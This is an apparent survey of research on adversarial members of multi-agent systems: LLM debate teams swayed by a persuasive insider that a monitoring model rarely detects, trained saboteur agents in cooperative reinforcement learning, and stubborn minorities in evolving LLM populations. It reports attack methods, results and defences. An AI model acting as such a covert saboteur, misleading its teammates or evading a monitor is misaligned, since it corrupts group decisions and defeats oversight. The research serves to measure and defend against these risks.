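In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. One had instructions to argue for a given wrong answer. Its vote counted in every round, so any change between the first round and the last reflects the discussion's effect on the other two agents. With GPT-3.5, the majority's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points over the debate, depending on the subject, and agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points. With GPT-4o, accuracy changed less, by between −6 and +9 points, and on all four sets of questions the agents agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start.

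*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a single persuasive agent lowered a debating team's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. The adversary did more damage when it could choose the best of several drafts or look up supporting documents, even poor ones.

*Persuasion from Within* separates the effect of persuasion from that of voting by scoring only the three honest agents' answers. Without an adversary, these agents answered 68.9% of a set of hard exam questions correctly. Their accuracy fell to 56.4% against a version of Kraidia and colleagues' method, and to 25.4%, a loss of 43.5 points, against an insider trained specifically to persuade them. The insider ran on a smaller model than its victims, so it succeeded through skill at persuasion rather than greater knowledge. A monitoring model that read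 the transcripts identified the insider in 13% of the debates that had one, and accused an agent in 20.5% of the debates that had none.

Three methods of filtering messages left the honest agents' accuracy between 32% and 46%. Training them on examples of these attacks brought it back to 68.8% and also protected them against a different persuader. But the insider had no chance to adapt to the trained agents, so a later version might do better against them.

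*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any persuasion. In its debates, which used GPT-4o by default, three of five agents colluded on the same wrong answer. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer gave it up. The team's final answer was still wrong on 28.3% of the questions that it got right without an attack, because the honest agents were outnumbered. The three colluders would have won every simple majority vote, but in this system a separate model reads all the answers and writes the final one, and it evidently did more than count votes.

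The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues gave their adversaries instructions but no training in persuasion, and GPT-4o had also resisted the adversary in the experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues. The trained insider faced Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Reasoning models may be harder to sway. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that they hold on to their initial beliefs much more firmly than other models do, but also become far more persuasive when others can read their reasoning. A team of such models would therefore resist an ordinary saboteur better, but a saboteur that was itself a reasoning model would be more dangerous to it.

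### Who speaks first

The order of speaking affects how far a false answer spreads. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, put one or two adversaries among one to five honest agents and compared three ways of organising three rounds of discussion:

- In One-By-One, the agents speak in turn from the start, so later speakers hear earlier answers before giving their own.
- In Self-Consistency One-By-One, each agent first answers alone, and they take turns after that.
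- In Simultaneous-Talk, everyone answers at once in every round, having seen only the previous round's answers.

They scored each team with a System Defense Index. For a single honest agent, the index is the share of rounds in which the agent does not give the adversary's answer, multiplied by *t*/(*T* + 1), where *T* is the number of rounds and *t* is the round in which the agent first gives that answer (or *T* + 1 if it never does). An early conversion therefore lowers both factors. Over three rounds, an agent that never gives the adversary's answer scores 1, one that gives it only in round 3 scores 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.5, and one that gives it in rounds 2 and 3 scores 1/3 × 2/4 = 0.17.

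Teams generally scored highest with Simultaneous-Talk and lowest with One-By-One. The index excludes agents that already give the adversary's answer in round 1. This should raise One-By-One's scores, since the adversary can persuade agents there before they first answer, so its low scores are more convincing. Asking agents to double-check their own answers also helped, as did keeping the adversary out until the others had reached a consensus.

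Teams were easier to mislead about a long text than about facts they already knew. With GPT-4.1-mini and one adversary, the index averaged 0.81 on general-knowledge questions and 0.67 on puzzles based on long stories. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* describes a smaller team, in which a leader works with a misleading adviser. There too, the number and order of the agents strongly affected the outcome, as did the names the experimenters gave them.

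### Do more members help?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger groups resist adversaries better. Amayuelas and colleagues tested groups of the same sizes and found that larger groups were more accurate overall but lost a similar proportion of their accuracy during the debate as smaller ones did. Kraidia and colleagues found that larger groups were not reliably better protected. *Persuasion from Within* reports that, in a game where agents had to agree on a number, its insider remained effective when the number of honest agents increased from four to eight.

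Part of the disagreement comes from which agents are added as the group grows. Zhang and colleagues added only honest agents, so the adversarial share of the group fell from a half to a sixth. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and third rounds on their general-knowledge questions.

| Model | 1 adversary, 1 honest | 1 adversary, 2 honest | 1 adversary, 5 honest | 2 adversaries, 4 honest |
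|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −58 | −45 | −17 | −42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −52 | −32 | −8 | −22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −58 | −31 | −6 | −20 |
| QwQ-32B | −14 | −5 | −5 | −14 |

The second and fourth columns of numbers have the same proportion of adversaries. At that proportion, doubling the group reduced the loss for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama, made little difference for GPT-3.5 and increased the loss for QwQ. Most of the protection in larger groups therefore comes from lowering the adversary's share. Amayuelas and colleagues also kept to one adversary, so its share doesn't explain why they saw no smaller decline in larger groups. They used questions about popular misconceptions, where the same false argument may persuade all the honest agents, as in the example where extra members could not help.

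An honest agent running on a different model can protect correct answers better than another copy of the same model. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran three-agent debates on maths problems and looked at those that every honest agent had solved at the start. They counted how often at least one honest agent had switched to a wrong answer by the end. With three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B, this happened on 13.6% of the problems, so debate can lead agents to abandon correct answers even without an adversary. When one copy was made adversarial, the figure rose to 30.8%. They then replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest agent running on gpt-oss-120b, and the figure fell to 6.1%.

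Some of that improvement may come from the newcomer's own steadiness, because its answers count among the honest ones. The adversary's effect also varied between models. For GPT-4.1 on the same kind of problem, the adversary raised the rate only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

### Do more rounds help?

Longer debates offer little protection. Amayuelas and colleagues extended their debates to nine rounds and found that agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. In Zhang and colleagues' smallest groups, most of the loss came in the first exchange. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that even among honest agents, accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as debates went on, and slipped slightly on maths problems after the first few rounds.

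In Camel, conversations that failed to produce working code ran longer than those that succeeded, and the gap was larger with injected errors. With injected errors, failed conversations averaged 11.6 rounds and successful ones 8.9. Without them, the averages were 9.8 and 9.3. The agents spent the extra rounds on problems they still could not solve.

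## Adversaries trained to do harm: cooperative reinforcement learning

Training made the insider in the debate experiments much more harmful. Researchers in reinforcement learning have trained adversaries since at least 2019. Their agents are mostly small neural networks that control robots or game characters. An adversary can therefore practise against its victims millions of times, and the attack and the defence have an exact mathematical form.

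In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn to earn a reward that they all share. At each step, every agent sees part of its surroundings and chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that turns what the agent has seen so far into a probability for each action. The team then receives a reward. Writing *r*ₜ for the reward at step *t*, the agents aim for the highest expected return

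*J* = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. No agent gains by defecting, because all of them receive the same reward, so these tasks are not social dilemmas. The teams are fragile for another reason. Agents that practise together come to rely on one another's habits, and a teammate that drops those habits puts the rest in situations they have rarely met.

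Many of the experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the enemy follows a script. Good teams focus their fire on one enemy at a time, and wounded units step back so that the enemy has to chase them.

### The attack and the defence

An attacker takes over one member of a trained team, agent *i*, and gives it a new policy, σ. The other members keep the policies they had, written π₋ᵢ. The attacker looks for the σ that leaves the team with the lowest return:

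min over σ of *J*(σ, π₋ᵢ).

Because the other agents no longer learn, the adversary can treat them as part of the environment. Any standard learning algorithm can then train it by reversing the sign of the reward. Training may miss the most harmful policy, so the damage seen in an experiment is a lower limit on the possible damage.

The defender chooses the team's policies, π, knowing that the attacker will respond to them:

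max over π of [min over σ of *J*(σ, π₋ᵢ)].

In practice, researchers train both sides together. The adversary learns to hurt the current team, and the team learns to withstand the current adversary.

### A matching game

In a small example game, two agents each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 10 points if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Two honest agents that have learned the game always play A. The table gives the team's average points when one honest agent is paired with different partners.

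| Honest agent's policy | Honest partner that plays A | Saboteur that plays at random | Saboteur trained against this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A with probability 3/8, otherwise B | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Against an agent that always plays A, the trained saboteur simply learns to play B.

The last row is the max–min solution. If the honest agent plays A with probability *p*, the team averages 10*p* points when the saboteur plays A and 6(1 − *p*) when it plays B. The saboteur picks whichever is lower, so the honest agent does best where the two are equal, at *p* = 3/8. This policy guarantees the team an average of 3.75 points, more than any other policy.

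That guarantee lowers the agents' score when there is no saboteur. Two honest agents that both use the safe mix match on A with probability 9/64 and on B with probability 25/64, which again averages 3.75 points. Without this protection, they could have earned 10.

The protection is worth using only if sabotage is likely enough. Suppose the partner is a trained saboteur with probability *q* and otherwise always plays A. Always playing A then earns 10(1 − *q*) on average. When *q* is below 0.625, this is more than 3.75, and no other mix does better.

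Testing the usual pair with only a random saboteur would suggest that sabotage halves the team's score, when it can reduce it to zero. Testing with a scripted adversary also reveals only some of the possible harm. But preparing the pair only for the worst case would sacrifice most of what they gain by cooperating.

### From robot contests to teams

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries for zero-sum contests between two simulated robots. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the trained adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and seeing this made the runner move poorly. When the experimenters replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a typical starting position, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time.

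Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of these contests. The runner could therefore cope with strange behaviour unless it was chosen to exploit the runner. The adversary needed less than 3% as many training steps as the runner. Further training protected the runner from this adversary, but when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that beat the retrained runner by physically getting in its way.

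They excluded cooperative tasks because even the best policy for one may be exploitable. In the matching game, for example, always playing A is perfect with an honest partner but worthless with a saboteur.

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to teams. The adversary earns a reward when the team fails and a further reward for influencing its teammates. Li and colleagues based their measure of influence on mutual information, which is how much one agent's action reveals about another's, but kept only the part that the adversary cannot raise by imitating its teammates. Imitation makes the adversary's actions predict theirs without changing what they do. They also trained a second agent to work out which action by each teammate would hurt the team most in the long run, and rewarded the adversary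 for making those actions more likely.

The attack did more damage than four earlier methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, half of them StarCraft battles and half involving robots whose joints are controlled by separate agents. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the adversary's nine teammates reached the enemy at different times and spread their fire over several targets, so the team lost more than one marine's firepower.

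Li and colleagues then tested the attack on ten small real robots that had to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the adversary drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. The new attack lured only one of the nine into leaving the group to join the adversary, but it did so with a policy learned entirely in simulation.

### Learning whom to trust

The safe mix in the matching game gives up reward partly because the agent never learns anything about its partner. If the game lasts ten rounds, the agent can start by trusting its partner and stop if the partner turns out to be adversarial.

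| Honest agent's policy | Points over ten rounds with an honest partner | Points over ten rounds with a saboteur that always plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 0 |
| Safe mix throughout | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| A until the first mismatch, then the safe mix | 100 | 33.75 |

The third policy keeps all the gains from cooperation, and against the saboteur it scores only 3.75 points less than the safe mix. A saboteur could hide for a while by playing A, but the team would earn 10 points in each of those rounds.

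Honest partners also play B by accident. Suppose they do so 5% of the time, and one partner in ten is a saboteur that always plays B. After a single B, the chance that the partner is a saboteur is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. That is high enough to justify the safe mix, but in 31% of such cases the agent would give up on an honest partner.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, built a training method on this idea. A hidden variable, θ, records which agent, if any, is the adversary. Some earlier methods treated every teammate as hostile at once, which made agents too cautious. Others averaged over the possible values of θ using fixed odds, and so could not adapt to the team they were actually in. The new method updates the odds from *H*, the history of what an agent has seen and done, and looks for

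max over π of Σ p(θ | *H*) · [min over σ of *V*(θ, π, σ)],

where the sum runs over the values of θ, and *V* is the team's expected return from that point on if θ is true. In practice, each agent has a second network that estimates these odds, which it learned from simulated attacks where the right answer was known.

The best policy may have to be random, as in the matching game, because an adversary can exploit a predictable one. Li and colleagues proved that their ideal solution does at least as well against the worst adversary as the solution based on fixed odds in the long run. The proof depends on agents eventually learning who the adversary is, so it doesn't cover the early steps, when the adversary may do most of its damage.

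They tested the method on a small matrix game, a foraging task in which agents have to lift heavy food together, and a battle of four marines against three. The uneven numbers are sensible because the fight is an even three against three after one marine turns against its team. Under the worst attack they could train, their teams came close to the highest possible score in all three tasks and matched teams that had been told who the adversary was. With no adversary, their teams did about as well as teams trained only to cooperate.

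The losing teams' battles show how a single adversarial marine can do so much harm. In one battle, the adversary walked away from the fight and two teammates followed it, leaving the last marine to face three enemies. In another, the adversary advanced and two damaged marines fell back as if help had arrived, exposing a weaker one that died at once. The teams trained with changing odds kept concentrating their fire and covering wounded marines.

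The method assumes at most one adversary, which stays the same throughout an episode. Li and colleagues regard it as straightforward to extend the method to several adversaries, or to one that attacks only occasionally, but they did not test either.

### Stronger attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced an attack that first interferes with one agent's actions, then with those of teammates, such as the ones that changed their behaviour most in response. The attack is timed to do the most harm.

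Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attack the interactions between agents instead. They split the team into two groups, hide each group from the other, and force members of the smaller group to act as independently as possible of the larger one. Under this attack, marines retreat from the front and a medical unit stops healing.

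The table gives the percentage of battles won, with five units on each side, by teams that trained in different ways.

| Training | No attack | Random disturbance | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 97.6 | 75.0 | 39.2 | 3.1 |
| Against Wolfpack | 98.9 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 13.5 |
| Against interaction-breaking | 99.5 | 93.3 | 83.4 | 78.7 |

As in the matching game, random disturbance is a poor guide to how much harm is possible. The gap was even wider with eight marines a side. A team trained without attacks won 83.0% of battles under random disturbance, but only 14.6% under Wolfpack and 7.3% under interaction-breaking.

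These figures exaggerate the effect of choosing harmful actions, though, because the attacks also differ in how much they interfere. The random disturbance forces one unit into a random move in 30% of steps and slightly blurs one unit's view. In the five-unit battle, the interaction-breaking attack can control one unit at every step, and it also hides teammates from one another. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of units, steps and blocked views. The robot contest comes closer, because the random blocker and the trained one controlled the same body.

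The table also shows that training against one attack may not protect a team from another. The team trained against Wolfpack withstood Wolfpack but lost most of its battles under interaction-breaking. Training against interaction-breaking gave broader protection. Teams trained this way could also cope with a missing teammate, winning 88.4% of eight-marine battles with one marine disabled from the start.

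Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found similar limits in 82,620 experiments with simulated robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. Teams that could handle disturbed actions often could not handle disturbed observations, and coping with small disturbances to every agent did not prepare a team for a large disturbance to one. The teams that cooperated best were also the most robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances grew. A designer therefore can't assume that a team that cooperates well will withstand serious sabotage.

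Even the large disturbance to one agent in that study was fairly gentle, since the adversary's policy replaced the agent's own only 20% of the time. The study measured recovery separately, by starting a new episode from the state the disturbance left behind. Some teams recovered well but failed while the disturbance lasted, and others did the reverse.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) reports how far a free-rider could exploit agents that were meant to share fairly, on a scale where 1 appears to mean no advantage. Agents trained against a fixed adversary scored 1.8 to 2.2. Those trained against an adversary that kept learning scored 1.2 to 1.5, and it made little difference how the experimenters organised that training. A lone free-rider profited most, because several defectors leave one another less to take, but the group as a whole may still lose more when there are several.

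### Does robust training have to cost cooperation?

In the table of battles, both kinds of robust training slightly raised the share won when there was no attack. In the matching game, the agent has to choose between the best reply to an honest partner and a safe policy, but in a battle some habits can help with or without an attack. Teams trained against interaction-breaking learned to send a healthy marine forward when another was in danger, and wounded units learned to go to the medical unit if it had stopped coming to them. Lee and colleagues also chose the size of the attacked group at random, starting from zero, so some training episodes contained no attack.

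*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) similarly found that robust training sometimes improved ordinary performance. The training prepared teams for changes in their environment rather than for a hostile teammate. Preparing for a narrow range of changes helped, but too wide a range made the teams overly cautious and they did worse. The range, which the designer chooses, serves the same purpose as the assumed chance of sabotage in the matching game.

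Some of a team's fragility may come from its training settings rather than from adversaries. Li, Mao and their colleagues found that adjusting ordinary training settings raised cooperation by 53%, robustness by 35% and recovery by 60% on average. Having all agents share one network, a common way to speed up learning, often made all three worse. Researchers who compare a new defence with a badly tuned team may therefore credit the defence with gains that better tuning would also have produced.

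### Are trained attackers too strong to be realistic?

Trained adversaries have advantages that few real saboteurs would have. They practise for millions of steps against teammates that never change, often with information about the whole simulation. They will also ruin a task even when they share its reward.

That willingness can make a test uninformative. Suppose the matching game had a third choice, C, that always paid nothing. A trained saboteur could play C every time, and the team would score 0 whatever the honest agent did. The max–min problem would then give the honest agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a game where two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour. An ordinary trained adversary collected no coins, so all seven test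 agents scored zero, including the robust ones, and an agent that tried to learn alongside such an adversary learned nothing.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow the adversary only policies that are the best reply to some possible partner. This rules out C but not B, which is the best reply to a partner that plays B. The trained saboteur in the original matching game meets this condition but still reduces the score of an agent that always plays A to zero.

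Restricted adversaries also did harm in a more complicated game, Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes in a small kitchen. A pair that had trained together scored 240, but one of its members scored only 4.6 with a restricted adversary. They blocked each other because the victim expected the cooks to pass each other clockwise and the adversary went counterclockwise, as a well-meaning partner trained separately might also do.

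Restricted adversaries are also better training partners. In the coin game, an agent trained only with copies of itself scored 0.98 with its usual partner but 0.16 against the more damaging of two restricted adversaries. An agent trained against restricted adversaries scored 0.93 in training and at least 0.84 against each of the two.

The objection about access applies more strongly to some attacks than others. Gleave and colleagues' adversary saw its victim's behaviour but had no access to the victim's network. The adversary in the robot-gathering experiment could not alter what its teammates saw, and the attacker could not choose which robot to control. Interaction-breaking requires much more access, because the attacker has to blind whole groups of agents. All three attacks still need long training against a fixed team or a good copy of it, and an operator can make that harder by keeping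 the agents private or retraining them.

The designers of most defences have an unrealistic advantage, because they know during training which agent is the adversary. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies teams that must learn while a hidden adversary is among them. It judges each policy by the worst response an adversary could make, so a team does not score better because the adversary it faced was ineffective.

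## Minorities that never change: evolving populations and conventions

A team can learn to resist an adversary by training against it. In many populations, though, agents change by copying whoever is doing well or by doing what most of the others do. A few members that never change may then also harm the group by leading the rest to adopt their behaviour.

### Three defectors among ten players

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, so players that will meet again need a way to make it score less over repeated rounds. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move.

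Suppose ten players each play ten rounds with every other player. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. Against a permanent defector, a tit-for-tat player gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, while the defector earns 14. Two defectors earn 10 each.

| Permanent defectors | Score of each tit-for-tat player | Score of each defector | Total for the group |
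|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | – | 2,700 |
| 1 | 249 | 126 | 2,367 |
| 3 | 207 | 118 | 1,803 |
| 8 | 102 | 98 | 988 |
| 9 | 81 | 94 | 927 |

Three defectors reduce the group's total score by a third, but each of them scores far less than the players they exploit. Defectors outscore the others only when nine of the ten players defect. In the group with three defectors, a tit-for-tat player that switched to permanent defection would drop from 207 points to 114. Defectors can therefore greatly lower a group's score without giving anyone a reason to join them. This depends on the other players retaliating. If the other seven always cooperated, they would score 180 each and the defectors 370.

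### Copying the successful

The Moran process, which Patrick Moran described in 1958, is a simple model of how strategies spread. All players play one another and add up their points. The process then picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its score, and one player at random to remove. The copy takes the removed player's place, and the cycle repeats until all players use the same strategy.

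With three defectors in the example, the next step replaces a defector with a tit-for-tat player 24% of the time and does the reverse 14% of the time. About 5% of runs from this point end with only defectors, compared with 30% if all strategies scored the same.

This calculation lets the process remove the original defectors. If it can copy them but never remove them, the result reverses, and the whole population ends up defecting after about 60 replacements on average. This happens because the process sometimes copies low scorers, and the copies accumulate while the original defectors remain. If players copied only those who scored higher than they did, no one would ever copy the same three defectors. Whether a permanent minority spreads therefore depends on how agents copy as well as on the payoff from defecting.

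### Strategies that language models write

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, ran the Moran process on strategies that ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. For each of three styles of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain English, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into programs. Each of the twelve players in a population was aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and drew a new strategy of that type for every match. The payoffs were the same as in the example, but matches lasted 1,000 rounds. The cooperative and neutral strategies behaved much alike, usually cooperating first and then playing roughly tit-for-tat.

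In populations that began with four players of each type, aggression took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. It would have taken over in 33% if all types had done equally well. When eight of the twelve players started aggressive, it took over in 35% to 66% of runs, compared with an expected 67%. The 66% came from ChatGPT-4o with the plainest prompt. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points a round against one another, while its cooperative ones earned 1.55 against them. Cooperators do worse when almost nobody else cooperates, as the lone tit-for-tat player did among nine defectors.

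Aggression usually did better when the experimenters gave every move a 10% chance of flipping. Willis and colleagues suggest that this noise hides exploitation, since a defection might be an accident. Noise also damages cooperation directly. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 points a round without noise but 2.25 with it, because they keep retaliating for each other's accidents. A permanent defector facing tit-for-tat goes from about 1 point a round to 1.6, so the advantage of cooperating shrinks from 2 points to 0.65 even if no one misreads anyone's intentions.

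Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In balanced populations without noise, the cooperative type won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the other two (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with the plainest prompt), the neutral type was narrowly ahead. The cooperative and neutral types differ so little that the aggressive share is more informative. It ranged from 2% to 27%, always below the expected third.

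The cooperative bias weakened when moves were noisy. In balanced populations with noise, aggression became the most frequent outcome in 3 of the 12 combinations, taking over in 36% to 40% of runs. With noise and eight of the twelve players starting as aggressive, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, most often with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It exceeded the expected 67% in three combinations (the paper's text reports two, but its table also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70%). The differences between companies' models are hard to interpret because each company's model also turned its own strategies into code.

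Strategies that almost always defect spread poorly. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated in less than 3% of rounds. Without noise, they took over in only 22% of runs, even when they started as two thirds of the population. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had criticised and rewritten its own strategies, the aggressive ones cooperated more and earned nearly as much as the cooperative ones. From the same starting share, they took over in 62% of runs. Cooperating more often was not enough by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies with the plainest prompt cooperated in about 29% of rounds with the other two types, but took over in only 12% of runs. A bot that always defects is useful for measuring damage, but we can learn little from it about how far a subtler defector could spread.

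### Selfish play in large groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), first posted in February 2026, reached a much gloomier result. The study simulated 512 users whose AI assistants ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user told the assistant to be either collective or selfish, and the assistant played a strategy that its model had written in advance. The assistants met in groups of 4 or 64 for games of 20 rounds. After each set of games, every user looked at another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. Occasional random changes kept every type in the population.

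In the public-goods game, players decided whether to contribute to a shared pot. In the collective-risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half of the group contributed. In the common-pool game, players chose between restrained and intensive harvesting of a stock that regrows. The table shows where the populations settled after 2,000 generations. Welfare is scaled from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

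| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half of all users are collective, about 6% of groups of four consist only of collective users, while a group of 64 almost never would. The all-collective groups earn so much that others copy them.

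But a contributor to the public good also loses more in a large group. The game doubles each contribution and splits it equally, so a contributor gets back half of its token in a group of 4 and only 3% in a group of 64. To separate this effect from group selection, an experiment would have to raise the multiplier along with group size.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these results are in tension with the cooperative bias in the Moran experiments, and suggests that population size or the copying rule might explain the difference. Neither can fully explain it, because the 2026 study used the same 512 users and the same copying rule for both group sizes. The game also matters more than the model. GPT-5.4 Mini produced some of the most cooperative populations in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player matches, yet its selfish version made up 65% of users in the public-goods game and 80% in the collective-risk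 game when groups had 64 members.

A more likely reason is that retaliation works poorly in groups. When a tit-for-tat player retaliates in a two-player match, only the defector suffers. In the group games, players saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so they could only punish a defector by withholding help from everyone. The shorter games probably also hurt cooperation. Selfish strategies nearly always defected in the last round, which matters far more in a game of 20 rounds than in one of 1,000.

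The study also tested fixed mixtures of collective and selfish strategies, which resembles planting a minority. In public-goods groups running on Claude or GPT, welfare dropped sharply when the collective share was down to about 40%. The rules of the common-pool game set a stricter limit, because the stock dwindles to nothing if a third or more of any group always harvests intensively. In a group of four, one agent that always harvests intensively keeps the stock at 44% of its maximum if the others always show restraint.

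### Minorities that push a convention

Agents can also copy a habit just because others have it, even if it is no better than the alternative. Conventions, such as which name to use for something, can spread this way. There is no social dilemma, because everyone gains from using the same name, but a minority that never gives up its own name may eventually get the rest to adopt it.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Agents met in random pairs and each chose the letter Q or M. If their choices matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent remembered its last few meetings, usually five, but did not know that it belonged to a larger population.

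Left to themselves, the agents soon agreed on one letter, usually M. This preference came from their interactions rather than from an initial bias. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 51% of the time. After two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, it chose M 85% of the time. But after two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this added up until all 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

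They then filled every agent's memory with successful meetings on one letter and introduced committed agents that always played the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the population to their letter.

| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn M (strong) | Committed agents needed to overturn Q (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
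| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents present. For Llama 2, overturning M took two committed agents for every ordinary one, so the committed agents were the majority. The thresholds also depend on the time limit, because most populations had to flip within 30 rounds, and a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

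Critics objected that the models might be reproducing training data about the naming game. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters answered that the collective preferences and tipping points were not trivial, and that the tipping points matched theory and human experiments. The match is loose, since experiments with people support a threshold of about 25% and theoretical models give 10% to 40%, while the language models' thresholds ranged from 0% to 67%. That spread is some evidence against the objection, because models reproducing the literature would presumably have stayed closer to its numbers.

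### The theory of zealots

Physicists who study opinions call such agents zealots. *The role of zealots in the spread of linguistic traits* (2025) defines them as completely inflexible agents that influence others without being influenced. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), an early model used the word more loosely, for agents that could change their minds but tended to drift back to a favourite opinion.

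How many zealots it takes to convert a population depends on how the other agents choose their opinions. In the voter model, an agent adopts the opinion of one other agent picked at random. Even one zealot eventually converts everyone, provided no other zealot disagrees, because the population can settle only when everyone shares the zealot's opinion. Adding zealots who agree only speeds this up. The three irremovable defectors in the Moran process won in the same way. But agents that weigh several past meetings, or look at what the majority thinks, can ignore a lone zealot, so the zealots must exceed some threshold to win. This threshold describes what a simple, predictable minority usually achieves, whereas the Byzantine bound holds against the worst possible liars.

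De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how language models respond to a majority and calculated thresholds from the results. They showed an agent the opinions of all the others, asked which of two opinions it supported, and repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. If *m* is the share holding opinion A minus the share holding B, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed

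*P* = ½(1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]),

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority and *h* how much it favours A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

For 50 ordinary agents that mostly hold opinion A, with β = 2, the theory predicts that 10 stubborn supporters of B will tip the group if the ordinary agents favour neither opinion (*h* = 0). It takes 15 if they slightly favour A (*h* = 0.1) and 6 if they favour B by the same amount. A small shift in preference can thus more than double the required minority, which would explain the gap between strong and weak conventions in the naming game.

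The theory also predicts whether the population will return to its old opinion when the stubborn agents leave. With β = 2, the population keeps the new opinion if *h* is between −0.27 and 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B to push them from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and the group kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, the model's own preference was so strong that the group went back to it after the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

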